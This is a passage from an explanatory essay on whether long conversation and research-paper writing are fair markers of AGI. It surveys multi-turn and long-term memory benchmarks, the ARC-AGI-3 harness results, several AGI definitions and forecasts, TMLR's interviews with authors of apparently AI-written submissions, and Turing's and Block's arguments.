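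Laban and Hayashi measured both what a model can do and how dependably it does it. For each task, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the task came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. A typical model's good and bad runs on the same task were about 50 points apart. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on how a particular conversation went.

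The usual cause was answering too early. A model filled in missing details with guesses, proposed a full solution, and then kept building on that solution even after later messages contradicted it. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. The two reasoning models in the experiment, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better than the others.

In a further test, the user gave the last piece, then restated the whole task as a list in one message, and the model tried again. GPT-4o scored 77%, compared with 59% without the restatement and 91% when it received the same list at the start. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the remaining 14-point gap, because the final message contained everything the model needed. The gap presumably comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

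Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models are capable enough and that the interaction breaks down because the model misreads what the user intends. They report that a method based on this view recovers much of the loss. If they are right, developers may be able to fix the problem without a more capable model. But it would still be a failure of conversation, because working out what someone means is a large part of talking to them.

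The size of the drop is harder to generalise. Few people give out facts one message at a time, although in a smaller experiment with two models the problem appeared even when a task was split into only two pieces. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would go worse, because their simulated user stayed on topic and always supplied the missing information eventually. They did not test people in the models' role, and people also make false starts when they get instructions in pieces. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the 39% drop is not an estimate for the models of late 2026.

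### Following one correction through three kinds of memory

When a conversation lasts for days, the system also has to retain the earlier text. Suppose a user says on day 1 that her brother is allergic to peanuts. On day 9, while asking for a cake recipe, she mentions that tests showed he is allergic to cashews, not peanuts. On day 30, she asks for a menu for his birthday.

The simplest method is to keep the whole conversation in the context window. Both statements are then available word for word until the conversation outgrows the window. If the system drops the oldest text first, it loses the statement about peanuts before the one about cashews, and eventually loses both. The model can also overlook the correction while it is still in the window. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 2024 with questions about a user's past chats. GPT-4o answered 87% correctly when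 given only the relevant sessions, but 61% when given the entire history of about 115,000 tokens, the word fragments that an LLM processes. So 13 of the 39 percentage points it lost with the full history had causes other than failing to find the right passage.

A second method is to have an LLM write a summary after each session and start later sessions from the summaries. The note for day 1 says "brother allergic to peanuts". The session on day 9 was mainly about cake, so its note may leave out the allergy, and the day 1 entry would then stay uncorrected. It would be worse if the note said only that the brother can eat peanuts, because this would overwrite the allergy entry without mentioning cashews. Wu and colleagues saw similar faults in two commercial products in August 2024. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as a chat went on, and Coze, another assistant, often failed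 to record things the user mentioned only in passing.

The third method keeps the original text in a searchable store outside the model. It has three stages, and the correction can disappear at any of them:

1. Indexing. The system cuts the conversation into items and gives each one a key to search by. The exchange from day 9 may end up under a key about baking.
2. Retrieval. On day 30 the system searches for items related to the brother's birthday menu. The day 1 message is a close match, and the day 9 message may not be among the results.
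3. Reading. An LLM answers from whatever came back. If it gets both messages without their dates, it has no way to tell which one is current.

When Wu and colleagues added extracted facts about the user to each key, the share of relevant items among the top ten results rose from 69% to 78%, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 67% to 72%. These figures come from histories of about 1.5 million tokens, far more than GPT-4o could read at once.

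*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) traces a real case of a fact lost in retrieval. The model was asked how many different doctors the user had visited. The history had 45 sessions, about 78,000 words in total, and the answer was spread across three of them. A simple search fetched ten sessions but none of those three, and the model replied that there were no doctor visits on record. A wider search found all three sessions. The model then correctly answered three, after working out that two mentions of a Dr. Patel were the same person and that a colonoscopy the user was only considering was not a visit. The first reply was as fluent as the second, so a user who had forgotten the visits would have had no reason to doubt it.

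### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Researchers use two sets of questions more than any others to compare such systems. The older, LoCoMo, appeared in 2024. According to *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), it has 50 conversations that people and an LLM wrote together, each with up to 35 sessions and about 300 turns. The conversations are between two named speakers, so the system being tested reads someone else's conversation and then answers questions about it.

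Many LoCoMo scores leave out the benchmark's adversarial questions, which test whether a system can recognise that the conversation contains no answer. These are the questions most relevant to knowing what is unresolved. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) drops them, leaving 1,540 of 1,986 questions, and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* explains that most of the methods it compares do not support them. *Remember by Asking* (2026) also excludes them in a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. In that test the same model builds the memory, answers the questions and grades the answers, so it may miss its own errors when grading.

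Scoring by software is no better, since a common measure, F1, counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) gives the example of a question about the number of doctor's appointments in March, for which the reference answer is "2". A system that correctly said two and named both doctors scored 7.7 out of 100. Most researchers therefore use an LLM as the judge. The same paper graded four systems with four judges, and each system's score varied by 3 to 5 points depending on the judge, though the ranking stayed the same.

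LongMemEval more closely resembles how people use a chat assistant. Its 500 questions cover five abilities: recalling a detail, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about dates, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the user never supplied the information. In one test of the last ability, a user who has mentioned only a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank asks how many fish are in the 30-gallon one. Browning and LeCun recommended a similar trick in 2022.

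People wrote and edited the questions. An LLM then generated sessions in which the user indirectly reveals the facts needed to answer them, for instance by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. Wu and colleagues hid these sessions among unrelated ones, for a total of about 115,000 tokens in the standard version.

The scores have risen a great deal in two years:

| System | Date | What it had to search | Correct |
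|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's own memory, GPT-4o | August 2024 | 3 to 6 sessions (97 questions) | 58% |
| GPT-4o reading everything | 2024 | About 115,000 tokens | 61% |
| Chronos, with Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard version | 95.6% |
| Archivist, with Claude Opus | September 2026 | Standard version | 95.0% and 95.8% |

The last two rows come from Chanhnourack, whose company makes Archivist. In two full runs, Archivist answered 475 and 479 of the 500 questions correctly. Chanhnourack acknowledges that he developed the system on all 500 questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. When the same judge regraded the same answers, three verdicts changed, which is enough to reorder the top of the table.

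Much of the improvement seems to come from better models. In a matched comparison, the full version of Archivist got 474 right, and a simpler version without the elaborate search got 454. When Chanhnourack gave identical retrieved text to a range of LLMs, the scores ranged from 93 to 479, although the LLMs also differed in their tools and extra context. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses indicating that, as context windows grow, these benchmarks increasingly measure the underlying model's reasoning rather than the design of the memory.

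In 2022 Browning and LeCun estimated an LLM's memory at roughly a paragraph. That estimate does not hold for current systems with a memory attached.

### Having a fact and using it

Most of the errors that the top systems on LongMemEval still make have causes other than retrieval. In Archivist's better run, 21 answers were wrong, but the retrieved text lacked part of the evidence for only eight questions. At least 13 errors must therefore have another cause, such as the model's use of the text or a fault in the grading. It is also hard to make a system catch its own mistakes. Chanhnourack added a step that reviewed draft answers, and it corrected three wrong answers but spoiled 11 of the 58 right ones.

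LongMemEval also tests a fairly easy use of memory. As *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out, every answer in it is a fact that someone explicitly stated in the conversation. The allergy example is harder because the user asked for a menu without mentioning her brother's allergy, and the system had to infer that it mattered.

Newer benchmarks try to measure this. *UTILMEM* (2026) tests whether systems can combine scattered and partly implicit evidence into a useful reply, and finds a consistent gap between accessing a memory and using it. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) checks whether replies stay consistent with constraints from earlier in the dialogue. As the dialogues got longer, recall of a single localised fact held up well and recall of facts spread over time declined steadily, but performance on the constraints collapsed. Each of these trends is based on 100 cases. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026)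 is the closest to the day 9 correction, because a good answer has to avoid memories that later sessions made invalid.

None of this shows how a person would do. *DiaLong* (2026) assumes that chatbots have worse long-term memory than humans, which is plausible for things people care about but less obviously true for LongMemEval's questions. Wu and colleagues compared systems with one another and with models that were given the relevant sessions. A person who read 78,000 words of chat a month ago and kept no notes might well miscount the doctors. An assistant could therefore be better than a human at recall but worse at judging what matters, and a single accuracy score would not show either difference.

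These benchmarks are also limited because the conversation histories were finished before the test, and another model wrote the assistant's side. The system being tested can't take the conversation in a bad direction, as the models did in Laban and Hayashi's experiment, and it has no earlier statements of its own to contradict.

### Simulating a long conversation

Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-Turing*, tried to extend the Turing test to conversations longer than people are willing to sit through. Their solution was to let the machine write most of the conversation itself:

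1. The model receives 100 turns from the chat history of a real person, whom it has to imitate.
2. It writes both sides of ten more conversations, each on a new topic and ten turns long. Each one joins the history before the model starts the next.
3. A real person then chats with the model for ten turns.
4. Judges compare those ten turns with ten turns between two people on the same topic, and say which conversation involved the machine.

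The pass rate is the share of verdicts that were wrong, so 50% would mean that judges were guessing. The 236 judges were volunteers.

| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.9% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 32.1% | 7.1% |

A third model, Qwen-110B, fell from 22.7% at 10 turns to 1.1% at 110. The judges read only ten turns in both conditions, so the extra 100 turns must have changed how the models wrote. Messages got longer, and Qwen's filled up with emoji. GPT-4 kept its style better but mostly agreed with whatever the other person said.

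No person took part in those 100 turns, which weakens the test. A model that continues a chat it wrote itself will tend to exaggerate its own habits. With a human partner, the real decline might be smaller, because unexpected remarks would interrupt this drift, or larger, because the person would raise difficulties that the model never raised with itself. The judges also never saw the first 100 turns, so a model could have contradicted everything in them without losing a point. The test therefore measures whether style holds up over a long text, and hardly tests memory. The models are also several generations old, and each rate covers only 25 topics.

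### Speech, and contact over weeks

In part of the X-Turing experiment, either side could send several messages in a row without waiting for a reply, a feature of ordinary conversation that the other tests leave out. The software delayed the model's messages by about 0.3 seconds per character and could discard unsent ones if the person wrote something new in the meantime. Over ten turns, Claude and Qwen passed more often in this format, while GPT-4 did slightly worse.

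This is a typed approximation of a problem that is much harder in speech. A speaker who pauses may have finished or may be looking for a word, and the listener has a fraction of a second to tell which. Someone who is interrupted has to stop, deal with the interruption, and remember what they were about to say. The tests described here were all in text, so a good result in any of them is not evidence that a system can handle this kind of timing.

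Models from 2024 and 2025 had already met the first two of the four conversation bars, the minutes bar and the lay-judge bar, in short Turing tests. The benchmarks for long conversation add no evidence on the expert bar, since none of them has a specialist question a system for hours. On the weeks bar, they test only whether a system can recall earlier conversations. Systems from 2026 can answer nearly all of LongMemEval's questions about a history as long as a novel, which is good evidence that they can retrieve what a user said weeks ago. But answering questions about a written history doesn't show whether a system stays coherent over weeks of conversation.

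A direct test would have to follow real people using an assistant for things they need, such as planning a move or preparing for an exam. Several dozen volunteers could do this for a month. Each would correct some earlier facts, leave some questions open, and return to them later without a reminder. Specialists would read the complete record and count separately the facts the assistant lost and those it had available but ignored. Half of the volunteers would need to write to a human assistant, who would have the same messages to work from and could keep notes.

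## What definitions of AGI and public forecasts require

An assistant that did well in such a trial would count as an AGI only under some definitions. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the LLMs of the day already qualified, partly because they could discuss a wide range of topics. At the other extreme, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition under which an AI must perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans".

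### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. If a system outperformed people in jobs that paid 60% of all wages but made up 40% of occupations, it would qualify by wages but not by occupations. "Humans" could mean average people or the people who do the job for a living. "Highly autonomous" is a little clearer, and probably excludes a system that needs somebody to pick its best drafts.

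The charter doesn't require a system to do research. Researchers do a small share of the world's paid work, so a system whose papers were all rejected could still outperform humans at most other work. That would be hard without conversation, since so many jobs involve customers or colleagues, but the system would not have to pass for a person.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) raise two objections to defining AGI by economic value. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. And a system has to be in use before it can produce any, so legal or social obstacles could keep a capable system from qualifying. They also doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021.

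OpenAI later adopted a five-step scale, from chatbots up to AI that can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) pointed out that this last step has no counterpart on the scale Morris and colleagues had developed at Google DeepMind.

### Levels of AGI

That scale separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it can do). A general system gets the highest level that it reaches on most cognitive tasks:

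| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches many existing definitions, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI". In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging overall, although they were already Competent at short essays and simple coding.

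Above the first level, the comparison is only with adults who have the skill in question, which for research papers means people who can write them. ICLR's main conference accepted 32% of its submissions in 2025, so the median submission was rejected. A system whose papers were as good as the median submission would arguably be Competent at this task, even though the main conference would reject most of its papers.

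A system could also be bad at research papers and still be a Competent AGI, because it has to reach that level on only most tasks. Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark or specify what share of tasks is enough, though they guess it will be very high but below 100%. They are firmer about two abilities, learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment fell short on the second, since they guessed at missing details instead of asking for them.

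"Levels of AGI" rejects the Turing test as a measure of AGI. It argues that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that passing can't be enough because LLMs already pass some versions.

Two later proposals address the vague treatment of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that this scale classes every system as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality instead. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), classifies the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

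### Ten abilities and a zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, has the most detailed scoring system. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The ten broad abilities it scores come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of data on ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

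| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, but the sample writing task is a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise. Research is not on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a separate category, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without people, and say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Fluent spoken conversation, without long delays or too many interruptions, is one part of a voice item worth 3 points.

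The zeros for long-term memory storage matter more for conversation. In the sample questions, the system has to recall an address from earlier in the day, or summarise the ending of a draft novel it read yesterday. It also has to apply a user's preferences and corrections later without a reminder, which closely resembles the example of the brother's allergy.

As of 19 August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published rescoring with a 2026 model. Anyone who does one will have to decide whether to count external memory. The best memory systems of 2026 answer about 95% of LongMemEval's questions, so a grader who tested the whole product could hardly give it a zero. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long context windows as workarounds that hide a missing ability, and a grader who agreed might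 well give zero again. They also invite people to estimate the score themselves, so either approach would be allowed.

Simply adding up the ten scores is also debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions can be called generally intelligent.

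*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores in ways that stop strong abilities from covering for weak ones. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. For ten scores from 0 to 100 it is

(x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

One zero makes the product zero, so GPT-5 would fall from 57 to 0. But one point out of ten for memory storage would raise it to about 49, while the ordinary total would rise only to 58. This measure penalizes missing abilities more heavily, but its result depends even more on whether a grader counts external memory.

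### What forecasters have to see

Public forecasts need a definition precise enough to settle who was right. On the forecasting site Metaculus, two questions about general AI are the best known. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, posed the easier one. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, had the same criteria under a grander name, so what forecasters once called AGI is now only "weakly general". A single system has to do four things:

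1. reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a prize for text-only conversation;
2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns;
3. reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
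4. learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on the exam or describe its progress in the game, so a collection of separate programs doesn't qualify. A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers can settle the question. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

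None of this involves research. The third condition could also delay the result for a reason that has little to do with ability, because a model trained on much of the public web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces the harder question, which requires a system to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The other conditions cover expert knowledge, programming problems and physically assembling a complicated model car. GPT-5 passed for human in 15-minute chats with online workers, which is some evidence on the easier question's conversation test but very little on the two-hour test.

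The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved from 17 October 2027 at the end of October 2025 to 23 June 2028 in June 2026, then to 3 September 2027 later that year. By then, the median for the harder question was 8 November 2030, about three years after the date for weakly general AI. Neither date is a forecast of when AI will write good papers.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including computer science research. In results from June 2026, the median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. That is about 20 years after the Metaculus date for general AI. The two groups of forecasters were answering very different questions, though they may also expect progress at different speeds.

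### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

An LLM has read enormous numbers of papers and conversations, so it may do well on either test by drawing on what it has already learned. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to remove this advantage. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The games use only basic concepts that people share, and people can solve every game.

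ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human. Scores therefore depend partly on how many actions a player needs. To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

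Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave the two models 0.43% and 0.18%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the scaffold that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The model's developer can set how much reasoning it does, and ARC Prize tried several settings:

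| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra with no reasoning effort in the second harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the first by 34 points. The model could evidently work out the games, but it did much better when it kept its earlier thinking. The same problem arises in long conversations, where a good model can fail because it no longer has what it needs from earlier.

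Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but those scores came from different harnesses. Under equal conditions Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. The 99.9% is also correct, but it shows what Astra can do with the memory arrangements its developer designed for it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the effect of the same two harness changes.

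With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games.

ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra is an AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, while most real problems are messier and more open-ended. In research, for example, part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which would bring its benchmarks closer to research. An expert quoted in Information Age doubts that any single benchmark could be enough, because AGI is supposed to be general.

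### One model, two verdicts

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definition. The consultancy Forrester had published a definition of AGI in August 2025, which it applied to Astra in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Forrester looks for three abilities and concludes that Astra is an AGI in the first of four stages. The first ability is building tools, which Astra did by writing its own software libraries during games. The second is learning by itself. Astra did this within a session but lost what it had learned when the session ended, which Forrester counts as just enough. The third is collaboration, which at this stage means only clarifying goals through conversation. Forrester says current models already do this, though unreliably.

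Under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, the loss of learning at the end of the session counts against Astra. A system that keeps nothing gets no points for long-term memory storage, so Astra would reach only 90% even with full marks for the other nine abilities, and AGI requires 100%. Nobody seems to have published a score for Astra. A grader who counted external memory might give it some storage points, but it would still need all ten to reach 100%.

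The two verdicts do not depend on a disagreement about what Astra did. I find Forrester's "yes" less convincing, because its general definition describes software that acts autonomously across domains, while its first stage requires only competence in one domain under close supervision. Forrester also combines evidence from different set-ups. ARC Prize saw Astra write the software libraries in a third harness, where it could run code, and not in the runs that produced the two famous scores.

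### How much conversation and research each definition requires

| Definition | Conversation | Research | Level required | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | As part of many jobs | No | Better than humans at most valuable work | Not demonstrated |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | One kind of task among many | One kind of task among many | Median skilled adult on most tasks | Not reached at the 2023 rating |
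| AGI score, from Hendrycks and colleagues | Spoken fluency, for a few points | No | Well-educated adult | GPT-5 at 57%; no later score |
| Weakly general AI, on Metaculus | Yes, a text Turing test | No | Within reach of a typical graduate | Open; median September 2027 |
| General AI, on Metaculus | Yes, two hours with adversarial judges | No | Within reach of at least some humans | Open; median November 2030 |
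| Forecasting Research Institute | In jobs that depend on it | Yes | 90th-percentile professional | Median expert: 2050 |
| ARC Prize | Yes, as one human skill | Yes, as one human skill | Learns as efficiently as a human | No claim that Astra meets it |
| Stage one, from Forrester | Enough to clarify goals | No | Competent in one domain, supervised | Met, according to Forrester |

No definition in the table requires a system to publish a paper. Two require research ability, but only because they cover every desk job or every human skill, and a paper accepted at a conference would meet a tiny part of either requirement. Every row includes conversation in some form, but only the Metaculus questions make it a test with a pass mark. So unless an announcement of AGI comes with a definition, readers will learn little from it about whether AI has the two abilities that critics say are missing.

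## Whether the two tests are fair markers of general intelligence

A test can be good evidence of general intelligence even if no definition of AGI mentions it, just as a fever is evidence of infection but not part of its definition. The test's value as evidence depends on whether passing is necessary, so that one fair failure would rule out general intelligence, and whether passing is sufficient, so that one fair pass would establish it. Neither writing a research paper nor holding a long conversation fully meets either condition, though some versions of these tests come much closer than others.

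### Why failing to write a paper shows little

Most people can't write a computer science paper, but we still consider them generally intelligent. A nurse who has never written one can learn a card game, calm a frightened patient, and notice that a prescription looks wrong. If AGI means having the breadth of one ordinary person, it doesn't require the ability to write papers. In an account by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen makes the broader point that people often assume an AGI would have to solve every problem, "but no individual human can do that".

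But "human breadth" can also mean the combined abilities of all people, including nurses and computer scientists. A system that companies expect to do both jobs has to match both, so failing at research would show that it can't replace researchers. On this reading, the paper test is necessary, but no more so than tests of thousands of other specialties.

The nurse has never studied the subject, and she might well write a decent paper after several years of training. An LLM has already read far more papers than any researcher. If an agent built on one gives up on a good question after a few weak experiments, as happened in the shadow evaluations, the cause can't be a lack of examples. The agent's failure is therefore more informative than the nurse's, but it might still be due to something fairly specific, such as poor judgment about how long an experiment takes, rather than a general lack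 of intelligence.

### What an accepted paper certifies

Passing the paper test would be enough to show general intelligence only if no system without it could write an acceptable paper, and journals set a much lower standard than that. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is unusually explicit about its standard. Its *Acceptance Criteria* tell editors not to reject a paper because its method isn't novel enough. Authors have to support their claims with evidence and show that some researchers in their area could learn something from the work. A system that could only run careful experiments in one narrow area of machine learning might meet that standard repeatedly.

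Readers have usually assumed that a paper's author understands it, though journals don't certify this. That was safe when nobody could write eight pages of plausible mathematics without understanding most of it.

In August 2026 Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, checked the inference directly. He picked ten submissions headed for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them first. TMLR published his account, *Asking Authors About Their Own Papers*, on 16 September. It reports that most "could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work".

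A Chinese report, 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), gives the details. One author withdrew the paper on receiving the invitation, another was too busy, and a third made an appointment and didn't turn up. Shah met the authors of the other seven, who included undergraduates, doctoral students, a university teacher and independent researchers. He asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then more detailed ones about particular formulas and experimental choices. The results were as follows:

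- The author of one paper answered everything.
- The authors of three could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details.
- The authors of the other three, all working alone, couldn't answer the basic questions. Two seemed to have almost no understanding of their papers, and the third couldn't find where the text supported the main results in the abstract.

Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, which the AI-text detector Pangram rated "100% AI". The one author who answered everything had made a serious error in a main conclusion, and admitted it when Shah pointed it out. TMLR rejected all ten papers but invited that author to resubmit.

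The trial shows that a person can submit a complete paper without understanding it. It doesn't show how common this is, because Shah chose the papers informally and only from those the journal was about to reject. It also doesn't show that such papers get through review, since none of these did. Shah did not question a comparison group of researchers whose papers were accepted, and some of them might also have had trouble with a formula that a co-author wrote.

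Other venues report signs of the same problem. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review, and accepted those that reached full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. It attributes much of the recent growth in submissions across machine learning to papers with no author qualified to review. In *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026) writes that the language-processing journal he helps edit rejects two-thirds of its submissions without review in some months. He blames a rising number of submissions, including some written by LLMs and some from people who mainly want a longer CV.

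Shah's interviews took him 20 to 25 hours, so TMLR is automating them. From January 2027, some authors will have to be interviewed by a program called greCAPTCHA before full review, according to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). In a study described by 机器之心, 31 researchers each answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen own-paper score was higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time. One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper to him beforehand, but still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on his own. However, the lowest error rate in the study was about 20%, so the program could wrongly fail many real authors.

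An interview like this would do little to fix the paper test for machines. The interview works on people because someone who didn't do the research will find it hard to explain the paper. LLMs can explain papers they had no part in, and Shah used one to get through the submissions in time. A fluent answer about notation would therefore be weak evidence that a system had made the decisions in the paper or could make good ones in the next.

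### Turing's case for conversation

Turing compared his test to an oral exam. Rapaport points to a passage in the 1950 paper where Turing says that examiners already use the imitation game, without the second player, to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In Turing's example, a witness has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. To give that answer, the witness has to know what a line of verse requires and apply it to a change the interrogator has just invented, so memorising the poem isn't enough.

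A strong argument for conversation as a test is that the judge can choose any subject and follow each answer with a question that depends on it, so preparing for one topic won't help with the next. Typed conversation also hides appearance, voice and physical strength, which Turing thought irrelevant to intellect.

The conversation test relies on the machine's explanations being its real reasons. In an exchange that Rapaport quotes, Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about the mathematician Vera T. Sós, and it replied that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asks whether this was the actual cause or a rationalisation, like the explanations that some split-brain patients give for actions whose real causes they can't report. This is only a partial objection, since people without brain injuries also invent reasons for what they do. In Turing's sonnet example,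 the witness's answer is still good evidence that it can reason about metre, even if it is poor evidence of how it chose the word "summer's".

Turing did not claim that a machine must pass his test to count as thinking. He raised the possibility that a machine might fail because its thinking, though it deserves the name, is very different from a person's. He replied only that we needn't worry about this if a machine passes.

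### Block's lookup table

The best-known objection to sufficiency comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 described a machine that could pass a Turing test of any fixed length without thinking. For an hour-long test, its programmers would write down every sensible conversation that could be typed in an hour. After each message from the judge, the machine would find a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and send the next line. It could discuss sonnets as well as its programmers could, but only by looking up replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

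Nobody could build this machine, because its table would be too large. For a rough estimate, suppose that each character a judge types has, on average, two sensible possibilities, which is close to standard estimates for English. If the judge sends four messages of 50 characters, the table needs replies for 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, different sequences, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. With eleven such messages, about as many as judges sent in the 15-minute Turing tests, the number of sequences exceeds 10¹⁶⁵. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

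Defenders of the conversation test can point out that a machine small enough to fit in a building can't pass a long test using only stored replies. It must have picked up regularities in language and in the things people talk about. Doing that well on any subject a judge raises is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin calls the size argument true but irrelevant. He says the table was only meant to show that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, which leaves open how small that system could be. He adds that LLMs prove such a system needn't be larger than the visible universe.

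His first reply seems right. If an impossible machine could pass without intelligence, then passing can't be what intelligence means. But passing can still be evidence of intelligence, because no judge will ever meet Block's machine. His addition is weaker, since it assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, and the test was supposed to help decide whether they are.

Rapaport takes nearly the opposite view to Block. We judge other people by what they say and do, without examining their neurons, and he thinks a machine's internal processing matters only if its output falls short. He also thinks the verdict depends on the judge, and cites Turing's 1948 remark that one person may see intelligence in an object while another, who has worked out the rules it follows, does not.

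### French's objection about human experience

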